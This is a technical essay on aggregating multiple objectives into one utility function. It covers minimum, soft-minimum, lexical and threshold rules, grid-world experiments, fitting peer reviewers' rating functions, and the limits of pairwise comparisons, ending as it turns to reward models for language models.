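
The ranking also depends on normalisation, as with the town's safety scale. A designer can make up for a change of unit in a weighted sum by adjusting the weight, but the minimum has no weights.

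Having many objectives causes a further problem when the agent can always do nothing, which scores 0 on all of them. The agent will then take an action only if it leaves no objective below 0. Suppose each action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives. Only about 4% of actions harm none of them, so the agent will often do nothing. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) calls this "decision paralysis" and suggests that the agent ask a human for help when its rule blocks an action that a plain sum would choose and it has no other usable plan.

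Computing the best policy is less of an obstacle. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that maximise the reward of the worst-off group even when the number of groups is exponentially large. The algorithms break the task into simpler problems and are efficient as long as some other procedure can solve those problems.

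### Soft minimums, lexical rules and thresholds

A soft minimum, a lexical rule and a threshold rule each keep some of the minimum's protection. A lexical rule ranks the objectives by importance and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. A threshold rule requires a set level of one objective and then maximises another.

Suppose the town from earlier can have one of three histories. History P has 0.5 for safety and 0.5 for friendship, Q has 0.49 and 1, and R has 0.9 and 0.2.

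| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | P | Its lowest score is 0.5, just above Q's 0.49 |
| Soft minimum | Q | A large gain in friendship outweighs a tiny loss of safety |
| Lexical rule, safety first | R | It has the most safety |
| Threshold of 0.4 for safety, then friendship | Q | It has the most friendship of the histories that are safe enough |

The soft minimum in the table is −(1/k) log(e^(−ku₁) + e^(−ku₂)), which gets closer to the true minimum as k increases. An agent that maximizes it chooses Q unless k is above about 69. The soft minimum rises at least slightly whenever either objective improves, which helps the agent learn, but like the minimum it requires the objectives to be measured on a common scale.

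The lexical rule needs no common scale, but a person following it would give up all friendship for the slightest gain in safety. The rule also violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition, so no utility function can represent the person's preferences. Let L have perfect safety and no friendship, M perfect friendship and no safety, and N neither. The person prefers L to M and M to N, so continuity requires some mixture of L and N to be exactly as good as M. But a mixture with any chance of L is better than M because it has more expected safety, and a mixture with no chance of L is just N, which is worse than M.

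A threshold is easy to explain, but someone has to know where to set it. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.495 disqualifies Q and changes the choice to P. The threshold acts as a veto, and some rewards for language models also use vetoes. Giving strict priority to reaching the threshold violates continuity, for the same reason the lexical rule does.

In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker to travel far for the energy it used. When they emphasized saving energy too much, the walker often collapsed. They then added a smooth barrier, the logarithm of the margin by which the walker's safety score exceeded a threshold set at 80% of the highest achievable score. This logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. With the barrier added, the walker stopped collapsing.

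### When a maximum makes sense

The maximum form suits objectives that are alternative ways to reach the same end, when only the best one will be used. If a town needs one reservoir and has two possible sites, one finished reservoir is better than two that are each 60% complete.

Kim and colleagues tested a milder function with this tendency on a simulated four-legged robot that earned separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. With an equally weighted sum, the robot moved diagonally. When they replaced each total x with e^(x/50), so that each further unit was worth more than the one before, the robot moved in only one of the two directions. Choosing one direction is sensible if there is a destination in each direction and none in between, but choosing between friendship and safety makes little sense because both affect a town's inhabitants.

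### The split function

Smith and colleagues presented their experiments in July 2021 at MODeM, a workshop on decisions with several objectives. They wanted a compromise between the minimum and the plain sum that did not require a threshold. They argued that an agent should avoid a very bad result on any objective, because each may represent a moral theory with some chance of being correct.

Their method multiplies each objective's value by a scaling factor, transforms it, and adds up or averages the results. They compared four transforms, given here with a scaling factor of 1:

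- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) uses ln(x + 1) when x is positive and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.
- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − e^(−x) everywhere.
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) uses 1 − e^(−x) + x.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA) uses x for performance and −x² for objectives, such as avoiding harm, whose value is never above zero.

The split function passes through zero with a slope of 1. To the left, it drops more and more steeply, reaching −1.7 at x = −1 and −19.1 at x = −3. To the right, it keeps rising, but more and more slowly, reaching 0.7 at x = 1 and 1.4 at x = 3. The ELA curve is identical on the left but levels off at 1 on the right, while the LELA curve approaches a straight line with a slope of 1.

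All four are additive, although the paper's title refers to "soft maximin", and most of their components have diminishing returns. Whether they protect the worst objective depends on how much a gain elsewhere can make up for a loss. The table shows the gain needed to offset a loss, starting from zero on both objectives.

| Transform | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
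| SEBA | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 | 190 million |
| ELA | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The split function therefore resembles a sum for small losses and a veto for large ones.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues tested the transforms in four small grid worlds from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. In each, the agent earns one reward for performance and another, called alignment, for avoiding side effects.

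- In Breakable Bottles, it delivers two bottles along a corridor. When it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it somewhere from which it can be moved back.
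- In Doors, the agent can go around in 10 moves, go through two doors in 6 moves and leave them open, or close them behind it and take 8.

Smith and colleagues compared the split function with Vamplew and colleagues' best threshold agent, which first secures a set level of alignment and then maximises performance. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes. By the end, Smith and colleagues saw little difference between the two, so they compared average scores during learning, when mistakes still occur.

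| World | SFELLA | ELA | LELA | SEBA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 5.57 | 4.61 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.44 | 18.07 | 29.55 | 28.94 | 26.40 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 | 10.55 | −14.97 | −15.35 | 10.91 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 3.20 | 8.63 | −0.56 | 4.51 |

The split function never performed worst, but it clearly outperformed the threshold agent only in Breakable Bottles. Smith and colleagues think the function's steep penalties helped the agent learn faster there, because the losses started out larger than in the version with unbreakable bottles.

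They then multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. When they multiplied performance by 100, ELA's score fell to −16.3 in Breakable Bottles and −27.9 in Doors. ELA's curve is almost flat for large positive values, so the agent could hardly distinguish a good result from a better one. The split function still scored 5.4 and 4.9.

It was more sensitive to changes in the scale of the alignment reward. When that reward was multiplied by 100, the agent's score dropped to −4.3 in Breakable Bottles and from 11.1 to 3.0 in Sokoban, where the threshold agent still scored 10.7. When it was multiplied by 0.01, every agent failed in Sokoban.

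The exponential causes this sensitivity. With the original scale, a performance gain of 0.9 makes up for an alignment loss of 0.5. If the designer multiplies alignment by 10, making up for the same loss takes a gain of about 10⁶⁴, and if the designer divides it by 10, a gain of 0.05 is enough. Smith and colleagues designed the functions for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in these worlds varied much more widely. They suggest rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, which would keep the zero point in place.

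The experiment's score is a weighted combination in which a unit of alignment is worth 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the world. An agent that maximised a sum with those weights would have been maximising the score. The results therefore show how well each function works when the agent isn't given the right weights, but they are not evidence that the correct utility function is non-additive.

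The workshop comparison also had no plain sum. The team later added one and averaged the scores over 100 repetitions. In Breakable Bottles, the split function scored 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold agent and 1.5 for the sum. In Sokoban, it scored −10.3, compared with 10.8 for the threshold agent, so the later runs did not reproduce its good 2021 result there.

### Scoring each history or the average

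If outcomes are uncertain, a designer must also decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over possible histories. Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin between histories that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives. Both histories have a minimum of 0, so the expected minimum is 0. But the average score on each objective is 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. A certain (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4 either way, so the agent prefers it to the coin flip if the designer takes the minimum first, but prefers the coin flip if the designer averages first. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum.

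According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the choice depends on whether the user's utility comes from one run of a policy or from many. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues give an example of each in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026). A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about that outcome. A company whose servers process many videos a day cares about average power use and average delay.

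Kim and colleagues' *AETDICE* gives an example where the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the paper's figures. If the designer applies the utility to each history's totals, (4, 4) is best, scoring log 16 against log 9 for the others. If the designer applies it to the average totals, a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is best, because it averages (5, 5) and scores log 25. A weighted sum of the totals always favours (9, 1) or (1, 9) over (4, 4).

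They found the same pattern in a simulation of a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the agent that scored each history consistently served both groups, while the agent that scored the average served only one randomly chosen group in each episode. In one situation where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the agent that scored each history switched to the second group, and the agent that scored the average kept serving the first.

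A utility function over histories requires the first method. Expected utility is an average over the possible histories, so a lottery can never be worth more than the best one. Scoring the average breaks this rule, since the coin flip is worth 0.5 although both of its possible histories are worth 0. If someone thinks tossing a coin is fairer than favouring one side, the utility function can include the fairness of the procedure, which is a property of the history.

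The apparent advantage of averaging often disappears over longer histories. If the agent chooses every day and cares about its totals over the whole history, it can alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which guarantees an average of (0.5, 0.5) over an even number of days. Even choosing between them by a daily coin flip gives an expected minimum of 0.46 over 100 days, which is better than choosing (0.4, 0.4) every day. But if each day's balance matters separately, (0.4, 0.4) is still best.

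### What each method requires of the agent

Scoring each history makes learning more complicated. Standard methods use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the value of what follows. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that non-linear utilities are incompatible with this equation because the utility of a total is no longer the sum of the utilities of its parts. Kim and colleagues solve the problem by letting the agent remember its totals so far. The reward for each step is the utility of the totals after it minus the utility of the totals before it, so the rewards over a whole history sum to the utility of the final totals. For example, if n passengers from a group are worth √n, the fourth passenger from one group adds 0.27, while the first from another adds 1.

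Scoring the average can require the agent to act at random. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximises the lowest of the average totals, but its method can find suitable weights without determining which policy to follow. In the coin-flip example, equal weights give (1, 0), (0, 1) and every random mixture of the two the same score, 0.5, so the weights don't identify the even mixture as the one to choose. The paper solves this by adding a small bonus for randomness. In its example, the probabilities of two actions both approach one half as the bonus shrinks to zero.

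Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) find in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that both randomness and changing behaviour over time can make policies fairer. One of their methods gives the agent a record of its past rewards, much as Kim and colleagues do.

In the 2021 experiments, Smith and colleagues applied their transforms to the agents' estimates of the average reward still to come, rather than fully scoring each history. This weakens the protection against rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of an alignment loss of 10 and otherwise does no harm. The average loss is 1, which the split function turns into a penalty of 1.7. Applying the function to each history before averaging would give an expected penalty of about 2,200.

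### Several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that harm can depend on several timescales at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks that involve toxic substances. A large dose can hurt a worker the same day, while smaller doses can do harm through the monthly total or average exposure over years. A utility function over long histories can include all three measures, because each is a property of the same history.

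Mertens and colleagues trained one agent for each timescale and another to maximise the product of all three utilities. The agent trained on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept everyone close to a limit of 400 units. The agent trained on long-run averages protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third, and the agent trained on the product did so even more. The researchers conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection.

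The sacrifice may have more to do with the form of the utility function than with the timescale. For both monthly totals and long-run averages, the utility function is a sum of S-shaped utilities, one for each worker. Each is close to 1 well below the exposure limit, 0.5 at the limit and close to 0 far above it. If all three workers are at the limit of 400 units, the sum is 1.5. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, the monthly totals can be about 190, 120 and 1,680 units, ignoring random variation, and the sum is 1.98. The sum is higher when the harm is concentrated on one person because further exposure barely lowers the utility of a worker who is already far above the limit.

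Random variation in the monthly totals is too small to change this comparison, so an agent that scored each month correctly should have preferred the sacrifice too. The policies may therefore differ because Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each timescale. The minimum of the three workers' utilities would be 0.5 if everyone received 400 units and almost 0 with the sacrifice.

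## Peer reviewers' ratings: a weighted sum against a flexible model

In the cases so far, someone first chose the form of a utility function, then measured or tested it. With a large enough record of past judgments, a researcher can instead infer the form from those judgments. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use such a record from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its reviewers score each submitted paper on three criteria and also give it an overall rating. A paper is much simpler than a world history, but the reviewers have the same task of turning a few scores into one number.

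The record contains 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 conference. Each reviewer scored presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and chose an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. There are 4³ = 64 possible combinations of the three scores, with an average of almost 1,200 reviews per combination.

### A monotone function pulled towards a line

Kitch and Shah assume only that the rating is a monotone function of the scores. This means that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the rating if the other scores stay the same. Sums, products, minimums and thresholds all meet this condition. Because the true function might still be close to a weighted sum, they add a penalty for departing from one. Their method looks for a monotone function f and a linear function g that together minimise

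average of (f(x) − y)² over all reviews + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all observed combinations of scores,

where x stands for the three scores in a review and y for its rating. The first term measures how badly f fits the ratings, and the second measures how far f is from the nearest weighted sum. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a random quarter of the reviews.
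2. Find the best f on the other three quarters for each of 20 values of λ, which are zero, infinity and the powers of two from 1/512 to 256.
3. Cut off any values of f outside the range of possible ratings. If nobody used some combination of scores, give it the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that monotonicity allows.
4. Compare the 20 functions on the reviews set aside and keep the λ with the smallest squared error.
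5. Fit f again with this λ, using all the reviews.

An example with one criterion shows what λ does. Suppose equal numbers of papers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their average ratings are 2, 5, 4 and 8, respectively.

| Score | Average rating | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.45 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 7.65 | 7.3 |

With no penalty, the method changes the averages only where they break monotonicity, so it replaces the 5 and the 4 with their mean. An infinite penalty gives the best-fitting straight line. At λ = 1, each value is halfway between the average rating and the line.

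The penalty affects rare combinations most, because it weights all combinations equally while the first term weights all reviews equally. Suppose all 64 combinations occur, λ is 1/16 and monotonicity doesn't interfere. Then the value for a combination with 10% of the reviews is 99% its own average and 1% the line, while the value for one with 0.01% of the reviews is 9% its own average and 91% the line.

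### What the ratings show

Of the values of λ tried on the 2026 reviews, zero was the best, and the value that makes the function purely linear had the largest error. Kitch and Shah conclude that reviewers do not use a weighted sum.

They also found that the criteria interacted strongly. One more point on a criterion raised the rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. The criteria are therefore complements, unlike the goals at Woodward-Clyde, where success on one made the others matter less. Contribution was the most informative criterion, with 47% of the scores' power to predict the rating, followed by soundness, with presentation last.

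The choice of zero shows that the weighted sum is wrong, but it is weak evidence of how wrong. A typical combination has more than a thousand reviews, so its average rating is precise enough that a flexible function would fit better even if the ratings departed only a tiny amount from a line. The interaction gives a better idea of the size of the error.

The interaction might also come from the rating scale. Suppose a reviewer's rating were soundness times contribution. An extra point for contribution would then add 1 when soundness is 1 and 3 when soundness is 3, the same tripling that Kitch and Shah found. But the logarithm of this rating is the sum of a soundness term and a contribution term, and it ranks papers in the same order. The bottom of the scale could have a similar effect, because a paper already rated 0 for poor soundness can't lose more points for poor presentation. Comparing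 the flexible function with a linear one doesn't separate these explanations from a real interaction. The distinction matters less if the conference averages ratings across reviewers, since averaging already treats the gaps between ratings as meaningful.

The fitted function describes the reviewers as a group. If every reviewer used a personal weighted sum, and the conference assigned papers at random, the group's function would be a weighted sum too, so at least some reviewers probably do something else. But the fitted function may not match how any individual reviewer rates papers. If a third of reviewers rejected every unsound paper and the rest hardly cared about soundness, the function would show a moderate preference for soundness that no reviewer has.

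The reviewers may also decide on an overall rating first and then choose criterion scores that justify it. The method would still treat those scores as the cause of the rating.

### How much the weighted sum loses

Kitch and Shah give exact errors for the three previous conferences, which used slightly different scales. The errors in the table are average squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, for reviews not used in the fitting. The excess error is this error minus the error of the best possible monotone fit to those same reviews.

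| Conference | Reviews | Error, linear | Error, flexible | Excess, linear | Excess, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 | 1.518 | 1.491 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| 2024 | 28,000 | 1.531 | 1.462 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
| 2025 | 47,000 | 1.280 | 1.257 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

The flexible function removes between half and four-fifths of the excess error but only 2% to 5% of the total error. Most of the total comes from reviewers who gave the same three scores but different ratings, which no function of the scores can predict. The square root of the excess error suggests that the linear function is typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 rating points. Kitch and Shah find none of the differences statistically significant, but they compare separate margins of error for the two models. Testing the difference review by review would be more sensitive.

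The results are clearer for hotel reviews. In 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, travellers rated their stay overall and on six criteria, such as service and location. The flexible function lowered the error from 0.245 to 0.217, a significant improvement, and the excess from 0.041 to 0.013. With the other criteria at three stars, the curves flattened towards the top, which shows diminishing returns. For example, one more star for service made a large difference when service had one star and almost none when it had four. The conference reviewers, in contrast, rewarded improvements more when a paper was already good.

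Kitch and Shah also use the fitted function to look for unusual reviews. They compare each 2026 rating with the one the function gives for the same scores, and find an average gap of 0.9 points. If the conference accepted the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings, replacing the actual ratings with the fitted ones would change about 16% of its decisions. They call the gap "commensuration bias", but part of it may come from rounding. A reviewer who agreed exactly with the function would still have to choose an even number, which could produce an average gap of about 0.5. Many papers are also close to the cut-off. Under the same rule, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would change the decision for about 30% of papers.

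### The price of flexibility

The conference was an easy case for a flexible function because there were only 64 combinations. Someone scoring world histories would probably want more properties, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with each one added. A class of candidate functions is expressive if it can represent many different preferences. The table compares four classes for ten properties with five levels each, ignoring a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

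| Class | Free numbers | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with evenly spaced levels | 10 | 420 |
| Additive, with any component utilities | 40 | 1,700 |
| Additive plus all pairwise interactions | 760 | 32,000 |
| Full table | 9.8 million | 410 million |

With ten properties at five levels each, an additive function needs 40 numbers, four for each property, because one level can serve as zero. Including interactions between pairs of properties adds 16 numbers (4 × 4) for each of the 45 pairs, which brings the total to 760. A full table has 5¹⁰ combinations. Keeney's multiplicative form needs only one more number than the additive function.

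Fitting p free numbers to N judgments by least squares adds about pσ²/N to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, about 1.25 in the 2025 reviews. The last column uses this standard approximation to show how many judgments would keep the added error down to 0.03, the linear function's excess that year. If the true function were additive, 1,700 judgments would be enough to fit it about as well as the linear function fit the 2025 reviews. All 75,859 reviews from 2026 would cover less than 1% of the cells in the full table.

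Underfitting happens when the class of functions is too small to include one close to the truth, so more data can't help. If the class is too large, the fitted function matches noise in the data, which is overfitting. Kitch and Shah produced underfitting in a simulation where the true function was a weighted minimum of two criteria. With 50 judgments, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of their method. With 1,000, it had more than 13 times the error, because the linear fit had stopped improving. When the true function was linear, the two methods did about equally well.

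With little data, the method may need a large λ. In one dataset, evaluators rated designs for a robotic arm on feasibility and novelty, each with seven levels. People with expertise in both relevant fields gave only 89 ratings, fewer than two per combination of levels. For these ratings the best λ was infinite, so the method returned a plain linear function. Noise also matters, and the best λ was 8 for all 3,850 ratings but zero for the smaller set of 3,042 by outsiders.

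Kitch and Shah prove that their method is never much worse than linear regression when the truth is linear. If the truth is an arbitrary monotone function, their bound on its error falls roughly as N^(−1/d) for N judgments and d criteria. Halving that bound takes eight times as many judgments with three criteria and 1,024 times as many with ten.

### Between a sum and a full table

Allowing only some of the interactions can keep the number of judgments manageable. Under generalised additive independence, utility is a sum of functions of small groups of properties, and the groups can overlap. For example, utility might be u₁(friendship, safety) + u₂(safety, cost). Friendship can then be worth more in a safe town, and cost can matter less there, but friendship and cost don't interact at any fixed level of safety.

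Like additive independence, the condition can be stated in terms of lotteries. A person must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each group of properties has the same joint probabilities in both. In the example, this means the two lotteries have the same chance of every combination of friendship and safety, and of every combination of safety and cost. If only five of the 45 pairs among ten properties interact, the function needs 40 + 5 × 16 = 120 numbers instead of 760. Someone has to identify those five pairs, from interviews like Keeney's or from data.

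Monotonicity restricts the class in another way. It limits how the entries in the table can vary together but leaves their number unchanged. Suppose reviewers could only accept or reject a paper. The 64 combinations of scores would allow 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) different rules, but only 232,848 of them never reject a paper for having a higher score. Limiting how steeply the function can change could also restrict the class.

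The assumption of monotonicity can be wrong. Formal training at Woodward-Clyde and smiles in Armstrong's example were good only up to a point. An analyst can sometimes restore monotonicity by redefining the property, for instance as the distance from the ideal level.

A monotone function can also rank options in ways that no sum can, however the analyst rescales the scores and the total. Kitch and Shah use an example like the following, where 1 is the worst combination and 9 the best.

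| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Soundness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Soundness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

No sum can reproduce these ranks, because in a sum each step in soundness adds the same amount whatever the contribution. With contribution at 2, the first step, from soundness 1 to 2, goes from rank 2 to rank 5. The second step, from soundness 2 to 3, goes only from rank 3 to rank 4 when contribution is 1. Those ranks lie between 2 and 5, so the first step must add more than the second. But with contribution at 2, the second step goes from rank 5 to rank 8, and with contribution at 3, the first step goes only from rank 6 to rank 7, so the second step must also add more than the first, which is impossible.

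Kitch and Shah extend this argument to a class that includes interactions of every order, and therefore both of Keeney's forms. They prove that for some monotone functions, the error of the best approximation in the class is as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor". Because of that constant, the guaranteed error can be small. For criteria with four levels, the proof shows only that the average squared error is at least 1/4,608 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 0.15 points on a ten-point rating scale. The real worst case may be larger, but the theorem alone doesn't show that these forms are badly wrong for anyone.

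Models of intermediate flexibility also do better than a plain linear model on simulated choices. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) generated choices between pairs of options using five rules from psychology. They then tested how well a linear model, an additive model with curved components and two more flexible models could learn each rule. The linear model generally did worse than the other three. Three of the five rules were sums across attributes, so for those rules the benefit came from curved components, not interactions.

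### The case for simple models

The main practical argument for a linear function is that it is easier to work with. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in 2000 about inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), Ng and Russell held that linear rewards are necessary to keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can go into the features. A feature is any quantity that a weight multiplies, so it can be the logarithm of safety or the product of safety and friendship.

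This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because even a full table is linear in its weights if each cell counts as a feature. The argument therefore supports methods that fit linear weights, but not leaving out interactions.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined "improper" linear models, whose weights do not come from an optimal fit to data. Such a model may, for example, give every predictor the same weight. Dawes found that these models often predicted outcomes, such as graduate students' performance, more accurately than experts who judged each case as a whole. With small samples, equal weights sometimes even beat weights fitted by regression, because the fitted weights partly reflected noise.

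The exact weights matter little when good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose that three standardised scores have pairwise correlations of 0.5. A sum with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then has a correlation of 0.98 with an equally weighted sum. If the pairwise correlations are −0.4 instead, the two sums have a correlation of only 0.71. University applicants may resemble the first case, but a strong optimiser chooses among plans on the trade-off frontier, which resemble the second.

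Shi and Knox's own framework still uses a linear form. A designer first asks why each goal of a task matters until only fundamental objectives remain, and then finds measurable quantities for them. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which is measured by the length of the trip in seconds. An algorithm then chooses the minimum-cost set of quantities that covers the rest, counting a quantity as covered if all its causes are covered. Finally, a person's answers to questions about invented pairs of outcomes determine the weights.

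Each answer in this last step rules out some possible weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them changes no choice. With two properties, the ratio corresponds to an angle between 0° and 90°. If each question cuts the remaining range in half, seven answers reduce it to 0.7°. With n properties, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than n.

In Shi and Knox's method, each question concerns something the previous answers left open, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting that the linear form is wrong. Consider a person whose utility is friendship times safety. With friendship at 0.9 and safety at 0.3, this person would exchange 0.1 of friendship for 0.1 of safety, which raises the product from 0.27 to 0.32. With friendship at 0.3 and safety at 0.9, the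 same exchange lowers the product from 0.27 to 0.20. In a linear model these are the same question, so the person answers it only once, and the model can fit either answer. To find the problem, an analyst would have to repeat some questions from different starting points, as Keeney did with Nair. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so we don't know how often this would matter for real tasks.

Linear weights are also easy to interpret, but the interpretation can be wrong if the true relationship isn't linear. In an example from Kitch and Shah's proofs, a design is worth ¼ if it is only feasible, nothing if it is only novel, and 1 if it is both. If the data contain no novel but infeasible designs, a linear fit gives feasibility a weight of ¼ and novelty a weight of ¾, although novelty alone is worthless. Such mistakes may be common. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of 83 health research papers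 that relied on linear regression, of which only 15 directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

### Ordinary cases and extreme ones

A linear function can fit ordinary cases well but fail badly on extreme ones. Suppose again that the true value is the product of two scores, and that an analyst fits a linear function to cases where each score is 2 or 3. The best fit is 2.5 times the sum of the scores, minus 6.25.

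| Scores | True value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3.75 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6.25 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 8.75 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 6.25 |
| (5, 5) | 25 | 18.75 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 18.75 |

On the ordinary cases, the fit is never off by more than 0.25, which would be very hard to notice among the disagreements of real reviewers. But it gives (0, 10) the same score as (5, 5), even though (0, 10) is worthless and (5, 5) is the best case in the table. An optimiser would choose (0, 10.1) over (5, 5) if it were slightly easier to reach.

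Held-out tests do not protect against this, because the test cases come from the same source as the cases used to fit the function. Kitch and Shah define a function's error as an average over typical scores. If a function were wrong by 5 points in 0.1% of reviews, its average squared error would rise by 0.001 × 25 = 0.025, about as much as the difference between the linear and flexible functions in 2025. A conference can accept an error that affects one review in a thousand, but someone who uses the function to choose among all possible histories may choose exactly the cases it gets wrong.

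A flexible function is also unreliable outside the range of the data, where only monotonicity constrains it. If the fitted values nearby imply that an unseen combination is worth between 2 and 8, Kitch and Shah's method gives it 5, and above the highest scores in the data the function is flat. With λ at zero, the line doesn't constrain it either. Whether the flexible function or the weighted sum does worse on extreme cases depends on the true function, and ordinary cases can't show which. The only remedies are to collect judgments about extreme cases, which people may find hard to make, or to have reasons for the function's form that don't depend on fit.

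### What comparisons can identify

Kitch and Shah had numerical ratings to work with, but researchers often ask people only which of two options they prefer. The usual way to interpret the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score V and assumes that a person chooses y over z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(y) − V(z)))).

The constant β measures how reliable the person's answers are. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and neither does doubling the scores and halving β. Comparisons therefore determine only the ratios between score differences. If someone chooses B over C 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time, the gap between C and A is twice the gap between B and C, so C lies two-thirds of the way from A to B.

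That conclusion depends on the person making mistakes. If they answered without error, their choices would reveal only the order B, C, A. Even with errors, the model measures how easily the person confuses two options, which may not match the risks they would take to get the better one. Questions about gambles are therefore still necessary.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study a different gap, between single decisions and the rule that makes them. They consider a person who has several priorities for how an automated rule should behave across all cases, but who answers questions about one case at a time. They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models describe such a person exactly when what each priority recommends in one case doesn't depend on decisions in other cases, and the person can always give a definite answer.

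Equality breaks the first condition. In their example, a rule must assign two equally valuable goods, one after the other, to Ann or Bob (names added). Equality is worth 1 if each of them gets one good and 0 if the same person gets both. Giving the first good to Ann rather than Bob raises the value of equality by 1 if the second will go to Bob, and lowers it by 1 if the second will go to Ann. For a person who weighs both possibilities equally, these effects cancel, so equality has no effect on who should get the first good.

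Suppose this person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and Ann's share of the goods a weight of 0.1. Their answers to both questions will favour Ann. Someone who learns from those answers will give her everything, for a total utility of 0.1, when giving each person one good would have produced 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no method restricted to such questions can detect a priority that cancels out in this way, even with unlimited data and even if the researcher suspects that it exists.

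The result assumes that people treat all possible decisions elsewhere alike. Someone who answers with current practice in mind would reveal something about equality, but the researcher wouldn't know what they had assumed. Directly comparing "Ann gets both" with "one each" avoids the problem. The same holds for histories. Equality over a century is a property of the whole history, so questions about single moments can miss it completely.

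The second condition fails when priorities conflict. Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each option separate instead of subtracting one from the other. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has almost no reason to prefer either, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides. If those strong reasons are nearly balanced, a Bradley–Terry model treats both choices as close to a coin toss. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even if the reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

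## Language models trained on several scores at once

Kitch and Shah's reviewers rated papers that already existed. When developers train a language model on ratings, the ratings change what the model writes next, so a mistake in how the developers combine ratings of different qualities can grow as training continues.

### From human comparisons to a reward

In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores each answer. They typically fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, so an answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

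Developers who want answers to be both helpful and harmless can train a reward model for each quality. The most common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, according to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). With a sum, a harmful answer can still earn a high reward if it is helpful enough.

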